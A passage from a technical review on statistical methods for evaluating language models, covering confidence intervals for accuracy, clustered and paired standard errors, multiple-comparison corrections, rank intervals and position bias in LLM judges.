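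An average over all accuracies also hides the worst cases. Anglin held the true accuracy fixed at values from 50% to 95% and varied the sample from 10 to 250 items. At a true accuracy of 95% and 20 items, Wald and bootstrap intervals both had 66% coverage. With 10 items, coverage fell to 40% for Wald and 38% for the bootstrap. Perfect scores explain these figures almost entirely. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets a perfect score on 60% of 10-item tests, and both methods then give an interval at exactly 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

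When the bootstrap interval missed the true value, its lower limit was usually above it, so the method made classifiers look better than they were. Agresti-Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%, while Wilson coverage fell as low as 89%, at 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact method that guarantees at least 95% coverage by being wider than necessary most of the time. For a score of 10 out of 10, its lower limit is 69%.

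Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, added tests on real evaluation results. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that picks an interval method automatically, and the tests served to choose its defaults. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo simulated 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%. For the real data, Arawjo drew small random subsets from the results of language models on large benchmarks and counted how often the interval contained the score on the full benchmark. Coverage in per cent was:

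| Items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, simulated | 69.1 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Bootstrap, simulated | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Wilson, simulated | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Wald, real | 84.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Bootstrap, real | 85.5 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Wilson, real | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 |

Arawjo advises evaluators against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The real data support this up to about 50 items, but at 80 and 100 the bootstrap did about as well as it should. The bootstrap did worse in the simulations partly because 7 of the 12 pass rates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, where both methods are weakest. That doesn't make the simulations unrealistic, because many of the real results came from small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and a leading model on an older benchmark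 is more likely to score near 100%.

For right-or-wrong scores Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior did about equally well, and Arawjo chose Wilson mainly to keep the package's methods consistent. For numeric scores, such as a rubric grade from 1 to 5 or a text-similarity score between 0 and 1, the recommendation is a *logit-t interval*. The usual construction first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes their mean m and its standard error SE. It then computes an interval for the log-odds of the mean,

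ln(m/(1 − m)) ± t × SE/(m(1 − m))

and converts both limits back. Here t is the counterpart of 1.96 from Student's t-distribution, which is slightly larger for small samples. Suppose 25 answers have a mean score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The plain t-interval is 0.82 to 0.98, and the logit-t interval is 0.78 to 0.96. The transformation keeps the limits inside the scale and lowers both of them, much as Wilson does for right-or-wrong marks.

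In the simulations, logit-t coverage averaged 95.1% for continuous scores and 95.6% for 1-to-5 grades. The bootstrap's shortfall was smaller for these scores than for right-or-wrong marks. On 1-to-5 grades, its coverage rose from 92.1% with 15 items to 94.6% with 100, so using a bootstrap interval for 80 rubric grades is not a serious mistake. If every answer gets the same grade, the standard error is zero and the logit-t formula also fails. The package then uses the Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

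### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, while Bowyer and colleagues warn in their paper's title against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. They disagree less than this suggests, because Miller's argument is for evaluations with "a large number of questions" (two of the three benchmarks in the opening example have 2,500 and 5,000), and Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items. Both reject the bootstrap for a plain average, Miller as unnecessary and Bowyer and colleagues as inaccurate.

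The real dispute concerns benchmarks with tens to a few hundred items. Miller's third example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the paper applies the same formula to it. For right-or-wrong marks the actual coverage of the 95% Wald interval follows directly from the binomial distribution:

| True accuracy | 30 items | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
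| 95% | 78.2% | 87.7% | 92.6% | 94.2% |

Wilson's coverage is between about 94% and 97% in all eight cases. Wald coverage doesn't rise steadily with the number of items, because the count of correct answers is always a whole number and the interval for a given count may just include or just miss the true value. Wald's good coverage for 30 items at 80% is a chance result of this effect.

How well the approximation works therefore depends more on the size of the smaller group, usually the wrong answers, than on the total number of items. A model with a true accuracy of 95% makes about 5 errors on 100 items and 15 on 300, and the approximation is noticeably off in both cases. With 50 or more errors, its coverage is close to the 95% target. For a model with accuracy near 50%, 100 items are usually enough to keep coverage within two points of that target.

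The limits themselves show the practical cost:

| Result | Wald | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 30 | 70.0% to 96.7% | 66.4% to 92.7% |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 285 of 300 | 92.5% to 97.5% | 91.9% to 96.9% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.6% to 96.4% | 93.5% to 96.2% |

With 1,000 items, the choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals wouldn't change anyone's decision. With 100 items, someone who requires a lower limit of at least 90% would accept the model using the Wald interval but reject it using the Wilson interval.

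Small benchmarks are likely to remain common because expert questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students and lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, and MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. Large benchmarks also produce small samples when evaluators report results by topic. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

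Bowyer and colleagues do not name a benchmark size above which the approximation is safe, because that depends on the data. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, do no worse on large benchmarks and take almost no computing time, with their slowest Bayesian calculation taking 0.2 seconds. This argument is convincing for a single right-or-wrong score, and an evaluator can use the Wilson interval at every benchmark size.

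The Wilson interval is weaker for more complicated designs because its formula needs a count of right answers on independent items. An evaluator who has run each item ten times has an average for each item instead. Miller's standard error can be used on these averages unchanged, and it is a reasonable choice when there are several hundred items and the score is not near either end of the scale. With fewer items, the evaluator can use the logit-t interval on the same averages, though Arawjo's tests covered only single runs.

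Small benchmarks give imprecise scores whichever interval method an evaluator uses. Anglin calculated how many items an Agresti-Coull interval needs to stay within 5 percentage points on either side. It needs 245 items if the true accuracy is 80%, 145 if it is 90% and 93 if it is 95%. For 2.5 points, it needs 983, 562 and 314 items respectively. Evaluators can do this calculation before writing the items, while there is still time to change the plan.

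### Drawing the interval

Charts of evaluation results often show bars of one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the normal approximation works well. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that viewers nevertheless treat the bars as nearly certain limits and take a gap between two bars as proof of a difference.

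Suppose one model scores 83 of 100 and another scores 90 on a separate set of 100 items. Two equally good models would differ by at least seven points in about one such comparison in seven. The 95% Wilson intervals, 74.5% to 89.1% and 82.6% to 94.5%, overlap widely. But the standard-error bars, which run from 79.2% to 86.8% and from 87% to 93%, don't overlap, which makes the second model look clearly better.

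Many published charts don't state what their bars mean. According to the post, Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or intervals, or at what level. The evaluation group METR labelled its bars as 95% intervals. Arawjo advises drawing 95% intervals and always labelling them. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under the score, which is compatible with this advice because readers don't compare numbers in a table by eye the way they compare bars. Near the ends of the scale, though, a table should give both limits, since one standard error can't convey a lopsided interval. Borisov and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own results, which they give as a score plus or minus half the width of the interval.

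Even 95% bars are a poor way to compare two models, because they can overlap slightly when the models differ significantly. When two bars of equal length just touch, the difference between the scores is about 2.8 times its standard error. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. An interval for the difference itself shows directly whether the models differ significantly.

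The sharp end of a bar also tends to make viewers treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside it as ruled out. Arawjo's post describes experiments by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from *gradient plots*, where the colour fades out beyond the interval. The post proposes a version for evaluations, with a solid band for the 95% interval that fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. The plots in evalstats use four nested bands, at 68%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and leave out the dot for the score so that viewers look at the range.

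## Grouped questions and comparisons between models

The usual interval formulas for a single score assume that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so another question about the same passage adds less information than a first question about a new one. Items whose results are correlated in this way form a *cluster*, and ignoring clusters usually makes the interval too narrow.

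When two models answer the same questions, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the difference between their scores is usually more certain than their separate confidence intervals suggest.

### The design effect

Suppose every cluster has m items, each mark has variance σ², and any two marks in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

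mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The sum of m independent item scores would have a variance of only mσ². Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the score by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the standard error by its square root. The *effective sample size*, the number of items divided by the design effect, is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

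For a benchmark with 200 passages, five questions about each, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Its square root is 1.48, so the interval should be 48% wider than the usual formula gives. The 1,000 questions are about as informative as 455 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the interval grows from ±2.5 points to ±3.7 points.

Writing more questions about the same passages helps little. Ten questions per passage would raise the effective sample size from 455 to 541, and no number of questions could raise it above 667. With the same effort, the evaluator could add 200 new passages with five questions each, which would raise the effective sample size to 909.

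A weak correlation within clusters can still matter if the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety tests often generate their prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

### The clustered standard error

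In practice ρ is unknown and clusters differ in size. The *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for grouped questions, works directly from the marks:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

s_ic is the mark on item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average over all n items. The formula adds up the deviations from s̄ within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and sums the squares, whereas the ordinary formula squares every deviation separately. With an average of 80%, a passage whose five questions are all wrong contributes (5 × −0.8)² = 16, compared with 3.2 under the ordinary formula. A passage with four right and one wrong contributes 0, compared with 0.8. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the ordinary one when marks within a passage tend to agree.

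Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
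| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but they count as far fewer independent ones.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance decisions for industrial equipment, is a more extreme case. It generates about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

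Clustering does not always change the standard error. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied clustered standard errors to votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. For the median pair of models, the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one was 1.000, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

*GYROval* (2026), which tests language models for cultural values, cites the principle that whether a group is a cluster depends on how the sample arose, not on correlation alone. Passages in a reading test are clusters because its makers would have chosen different ones if they had started again. If every version of a science test would cover the same three subjects, the evaluator can treat the subjects as fixed, because differences between them don't make the score vary between versions.

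When there are few clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable and usually too small. GYROval gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), evaluations often draw their problems from only 2 to 10 sources. Small-sample corrections, such as CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, still rely on the few sources in the sample.

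A mixed model with a random effect for each cluster is an alternative to Miller's formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two agree when the correlation is the same in every cluster. When some passages have near-duplicate questions and others don't, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses a single pooled value.

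### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap accounts for clustering if it draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps all the items in each. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used this *cluster bootstrap* in *Beyond Detection*, which tests whether models protect users from rental scams. Their 300 conversations are 15 variants of each of 20 housing scenarios. For each of 10,000 resamples, they drew 20 scenarios and kept every variant of each.

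Llama 3.1 8B raised a false alarm in 19 of the 60 legitimate conversations, or 31.7%. The cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 15% to 50%. A Wilson interval that treated the 60 conversations as independent would run from 21% to 44%, about two-thirds as wide. With only 20 scenarios, the bootstrap interval may still be too narrow.

Clustering can also narrow an interval slightly. GPT-4.1 mini stepped in during 120 of 240 scam conversations. The cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, while treating the conversations as independent gave 43.7% to 56.3%. The interval probably narrowed because each scenario contains the same mix of scam types, which makes scenarios more alike than random groups of 12 conversations would be.

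A wider interval doesn't always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to propose an experiment based on each of 200 small sets of research papers. An LLM judge compared every pair of proposals for each set, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. The ranking came from a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. The six comparisons for each set aren't independent, because they involve the same four proposals. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples because the models were far apart. The smallest gap between them was about 0.5 on the strength scale, and even the wider intervals extend only about 0.17 on each side.

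### Several levels of grouping in tests of agents

Tests of agents often have groups within groups. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built the benchmark DigiWorld from 15 mobile apps. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending money to a contact, and each scenario has many configurations, which set the amount, the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen. The agent attempts each configuration several times. The overall score is the average of the 15 apps' success rates.

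Their *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples at each level:

1. Within each app, draw scenarios with replacement.
2. Within each scenario drawn, resample the amounts, stored data, themes and starting screens separately.
3. Within each configuration, draw runs with replacement.
4. Recompute the score, repeat the process 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

The apps themselves stay fixed, because the makers chose them deliberately and didn't sample them.

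D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmarks with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. They based the success rates and the variation between scenarios on real DigiWorld results.

| Levels resampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

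Resampling only the runs does so badly because it treats the scenarios as the only ones of interest. In the simulation, success rates differed between scenarios in the same app with a standard deviation of about 25 points, so choosing 120 scenarios gives the score a standard error of about 25/√120 = 2.3 points. Resampling only the runs measures just the variation between runs of the same scenario, which, over 9,720 runs, contributes a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

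The full method can also produce intervals that are too wide. Its coverage was 100% in other simulations, where scenarios differed little or not at all. A scenario's average already contains the chance variation of its runs, so resampling both scenarios and runs counts some of that variation twice.

In a separate simulation of single configurations, the 95% Wald interval from three runs contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. All three runs agreed about 74% of the time, and the interval then had zero width and excluded the true rate, for the same reason as with a score of 10 out of 10. When the runs disagreed, the interval was so wide that it nearly always contained the true rate. For example, one success in three gives an interval from −20% to 87%. Wilson intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

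The 25% figure is partly due to the simulation's assumption that true success rates are never exactly 0 or 100%, although DigiWorld results were nearly all complete failures or complete successes. If an agent really can't do a task, a zero-width interval at 0% is correct, so real coverage is probably higher than 25%. But after three failed runs, an evaluator can't tell whether the task is impossible for the agent or one it would complete a fifth of the time.

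### The difference between two models

When two models answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract their marks item by item. For right-or-wrong marks, the difference d_i on item i is 1 if only the second model solved it, −1 if only the first did, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. With b items that only the first model solved and c that only the second did, the average difference is

d = (c − b)/n

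The square of d_i is 1 on each of the b + c *discordant* items and 0 elsewhere, so the variance of the differences is (b + c)/n − d². The standard error of the average is therefore

SE = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

and the 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE.

Suppose the first model gets 830 of 1,000 items right and the second gets 870. Both solve 800 items, only the first solves another 30, only the second solves another 70, and both fail on the remaining 100. The second model scores 4 points higher. The variance of the per-item score differences is 0.1 − 0.0016 = 0.0984, so the standard error of the 4-point difference is 0.99 points and its 95% confidence interval is 2.1 to 5.9 points.

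If the models had taken separate tests of 1,000 items each, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 1.59 points, and the interval would run from 0.9 to 7.1 points. The paired interval is 38% narrower because pairing removes the variation in item difficulty that the two models share. How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree. Two models with these scores but unrelated errors would disagree on about 256 items instead of 100, and pairing would barely narrow the interval. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on the same 100 questions and found paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

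A reader who has only the published standard errors can recover the paired one if the report also gives the correlation between the models' marks:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation in the example is 0.62. Miller recommends publishing the correlation, the difference and the difference's interval whenever an evaluation covers more than one model. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Earth-science tasks for agents, gives an interval for the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Qwen3.5-35B on the benchmark's tool-use score by 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.172 to 0.214.

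*McNemar's test* gives a p-value for the same comparison. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the test statistic as (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which the analyst compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Items on which the models agree don't enter the formula. If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 30 to 70 would be very unlikely. For that split, the statistic is 15.2 and the p-value is about 0.0001.

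The normal approximation fails on small samples here too. If two models get the same result on all 100 items, the standard error and the width of the interval are both zero. The *Bonett-Price interval* adds one item to b and one to c before using the formula, with n + 2 in place of n, and gives ±2.7 points in this example. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong marks, the bootstrap's coverage was 63% with 15 items and only 89% with 100. The Bonett-Price interval's coverage averaged between 97% and 99% at these sizes and was at least 90% in every condition.

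When questions are grouped, the clustered formula applies to the differences d_i just as it does to marks. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On MGSM, Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points with a clustered standard error of 1.7, so the lead isn't significant. With the models' unclustered standard errors and the same correlation, the standard error of the difference would have been about 1.0, and the lead would have appeared significant.

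Clustering in the differences can vary greatly between pairs of models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten and treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The median design effect was 1.88, but it was 6.7 and 31.5 for two of the nine pairs, because one model's lead came mainly from a few subjects. These two figures matter only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range, and 14 clusters are too few to estimate them well.

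Pairing removes shared difficulty, but it can't remove the bias of a judge that marks one model more leniently than the other.

### Why overlapping intervals don't mean there is no difference

In the example of 830 and 870 correct answers, the paired interval of 2.1 to 5.9 points shows that the models differ. The separate Wilson intervals, 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, overlap, so a reader applying a common rule of thumb would wrongly conclude that the models don't differ.

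The rule that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference fails for two reasons. Two intervals overlap unless the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here about 4.4 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so even on separate tests a gap of 3.1 points would be significant. On a shared test the errors are also correlated, which lowers the threshold to about 1.9 points. Any gap between 1.9 and 4.4 points on a shared test would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap.

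If two valid 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between the models is significant at the 5% level, whether or not they were evaluated on the same test.

D'Oro and colleagues, whose intervals are otherwise careful, mistakenly take the broad overlap between the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld as a sign that the difference isn't statistically meaningful. They may be right about the difference, but both models attempted the same 387 scenarios, so only an interval for the difference could show it.

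If the confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores includes zero, that doesn't show that the models are equal. For example, an interval from −1 to 7 points is compatible with no difference and with a large one.

### How many items a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size when it exists. To be significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true difference δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of items gives

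n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

where D is the expected share of discordant items. This is Miller's sample-size formula for the case of one right-or-wrong run per model. With D = 10%, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 480 items, and detecting 1 point takes about 7,800.

| Discordant items | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 480 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
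| 20% | 970 | 3,900 | 15,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items, so many benchmarks are too small for the comparisons people make with them. On HumanEval's 164 problems, with 10% discordant, the smallest difference an evaluator would detect 80% of the time is about 7 points. An evaluator can estimate D from earlier results for similar models. If the questions are grouped, the evaluator also needs to multiply n by the design effect of the differences.

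Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than they do for a single score. Pairing removes the variation due to difficulty that the models share but leaves the run-to-run variation of both, which becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose two models each have a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.06. If their chances of success on each item are correlated at 0.8, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06 from the items and 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 from the runs. Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for the difference by 42%, but the interval for either score by only 15%. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

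### Choosing the best of many models

A leaderboard with ten models has 45 pairs to compare. Suppose all ten are equally good, with a true accuracy of 83%, and each pair disagrees on 10% of 1,000 items. The difference between any two scores has a standard error of 1 percentage point. An evaluator who tests every pair at the 5% level will find at least one "significant" difference about 63% of the time.

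The winner's score is also too high on average, because the top model has usually had good luck. In this example the top score averages 1.1 points above the true 83%, and the gap between first and last place averages 2.2 points. The winner's 95% interval contains its true accuracy only about 88% of the time. The same bias occurs when a developer tries ten prompts and reports the best result. Testing the winner again on new items gives a score without this bias.

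*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and notes that scores near the bottom of a leaderboard tend to be too low for the same reason. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and each new record was the highest score from many attempts.

Several methods keep the chance of any false positive across a set of tests at 5%. *Holm's method* sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini and Grok classified the same 546 patient descriptions. Only Gemini got 17 of them right, and only Grok got another 6 right. Their separate intervals overlapped, but the paired test gave a p-value of 0.035. The study had tested four pairs of models, and Holm's method raised the p-value to 0.104, which is no longer significant.

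A correction for multiple tests should count every comparison the evaluator looked at. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects over all pairs by default, so a user can't report only the most favourable ones. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method for 30 or more items, because it detects more real differences by using the correlation between models' results on the same test. For smaller samples, or when a model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, a refinement of Holm's.

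Intervals need a similar adjustment. The *Šidák correction*, which Arawjo recommends for fewer than 100 items, raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them together contain the true differences at least 95% of the time. A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.25. If the models with 830 and 870 correct answers were two of the ten, the interval for their difference would widen to 0.8 to 7.2 points, which still excludes zero. An evaluator who had planned in advance to compare only one new model with the nine others would need nine intervals, and the multiplier would be 2.77.

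### Intervals on ranks

Adjusted intervals for the differences also give an interval for a model's rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts one model as clearly better than another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse. If two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its rank is somewhere from third to seventh. An interval for that model's rank alone requires only the nine comparisons that involve it, but intervals that hold for the whole leaderboard at once require all 45.

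SOTA or Luck? uses resampling instead. It recomputes the leaderboard many times, records how often each model takes each place, and uses the same resamples to correct the top scores for selection. On one leaderboard, the 80% rank intervals of the two leading models both ran from first to sixth place, and the rank intervals of 13 models overlapped. Rank intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison would distinguish two models, so someone choosing between two of the 13 should still check the interval for the difference between their scores.

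## How LLM judges score and where they are biased

The formulas for intervals and comparisons take the marks as given, but an LLM judge's marks can depend on things other than the quality of an answer, such as its place in the prompt, its length or the model that wrote it. Some of these effects are now close to zero for the strongest judges on standard benchmarks, but they return when two answers are close in quality or the questions are hard for the judge.

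### What a judge receives and returns

Judges work in three main formats. In *pass/fail grading against a reference*, the prompt contains a question, a correct answer and the answer to grade. Here is a short constructed example:

```
Grade an airline assistant's answer to a customer.

Question: I cancelled 30 hours after booking. Can I get a refund?
Reference answer: No. Refunds end 24 hours after booking.
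Answer to grade: The refund window closed six hours before you cancelled.

PASS: the answer reaches the same conclusion as the reference
      and contradicts nothing in it.
FAIL: it does not.
UNKNOWN: the answer is too unclear to decide.
Ignore length, tone and style.

Return JSON with a one-sentence "reason", then a "verdict".
```

The judge should return PASS, which the evaluation software records as 1. An exact-match grader would have recorded 0 because the answer and the reference use different words. The UNKNOWN option follows a suggestion in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) to let the judge decline to give a verdict when the evidence is insufficient, so that it doesn't make one up.

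For a *rubric score*, the prompt lists criteria that a good answer should meet. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests several versions of this format. The judge can read one criterion at a time and return true or false, read all of them and return a list, or return only a fraction such as "2/3". HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 different yes/no criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a weight in the final score, but the judge doesn't see the weights.

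Other rubrics use a grade, for example from 1 to 10. Narrow yes/no questions may be easier to apply consistently. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), Reese, Haimes and colleagues worked with clinicians to write seven of them, such as whether a chatbot's reply validates a user's delusion. The best of three LLM judges agreed with the human consensus almost as well as two human raters agreed with each other (0.75 against 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). An earlier study of mental-health conversations had found very little agreement, and Reese and colleagues suspect that its ten-point scale and broad criteria were the cause.

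In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Dubois and colleagues note that some people also use the term "LLM judge" for language models that search transcripts for a particular behaviour.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the use of LLMs as judges to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced together in 2023. MT-Bench is still the most widely used test of judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, on MT-Bench's 2,391 pairwise comparisons, which come with verdicts from human experts, and on two other benchmarks.

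Many published scores come from older judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies and found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was the most common judge. A bias that has shrunk in newer models may therefore still affect the scores in a recent paper.

### Position bias

*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. An evaluator can detect it without human labels by submitting the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the first-listed answer in both orders, its verdicts contradict each other, and one of them is wrong unless the answers are equally good.

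Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench as the gap between the first-placed answer's share of wins and 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. For the median judge, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in about 9% of comparisons, while the earlier studies they cite found 25% to 50%. The bias has become small in some of the best judges, but a newer model isn't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o.

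Judges reverse their verdicts far more often when the answers are closely matched. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at the same target length. Four judges compared every pair of summaries in both orders and could not declare a tie. Between 24% and 53% of the verdicts changed with the order, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

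The layout also affected which position the judges favored, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout it was the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, but for only 7% when the article came after them, where it more often picked the second summary in both orders.

The same judge can show opposite position biases in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), on a benchmark of summaries, it picked the second position in both orders 273 times and the first only 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders 794 times there and the first once, although Norman and colleagues had found it only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. Evaluators therefore need to test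 a judge with the prompt and material they will use, rather than rely on a published figure.

A judge can favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others, so that the two biases cancel out in its overall share of first-position wins. With the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120B picked the first position in both orders for 11.3% of pairs and the second in both orders for 12.3%. Its share of first-position wins was half a percentage point from 50%, yet its verdict changed with the order for almost 24% of pairs. Evaluators should therefore report the share of reversed verdicts as well as the share of first-position wins.

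The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. Pombal and colleagues count a comparison as a tie if the two runs name different winners. If one run names a winner and the other returns a tie, the winner stands. Running both orders doubles the number of judgments and prevents either position from gaining an advantage, but it can't recover an unbiased judge's verdict. Suppose one model deserves to win 70% of comparisons, and the judge decides by position alone on 40% of them, chosen at random. If a tie counts as half a win, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, which ranks the models correctly but understates the gap between them.

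Zarei and colleagues tried to prevent the reversals by having the judge assess four criteria separately, write an analysis of the summaries before deciding, and choose "Equal" if it found no difference. Adding the analysis and the "Equal" option to the separate criteria reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the baseline, separate criteria alone, was unusually inconsistent. Compared with a simple forced choice of the better summary, the full procedure was more consistent in seven of eight settings and less consistent in the eighth.

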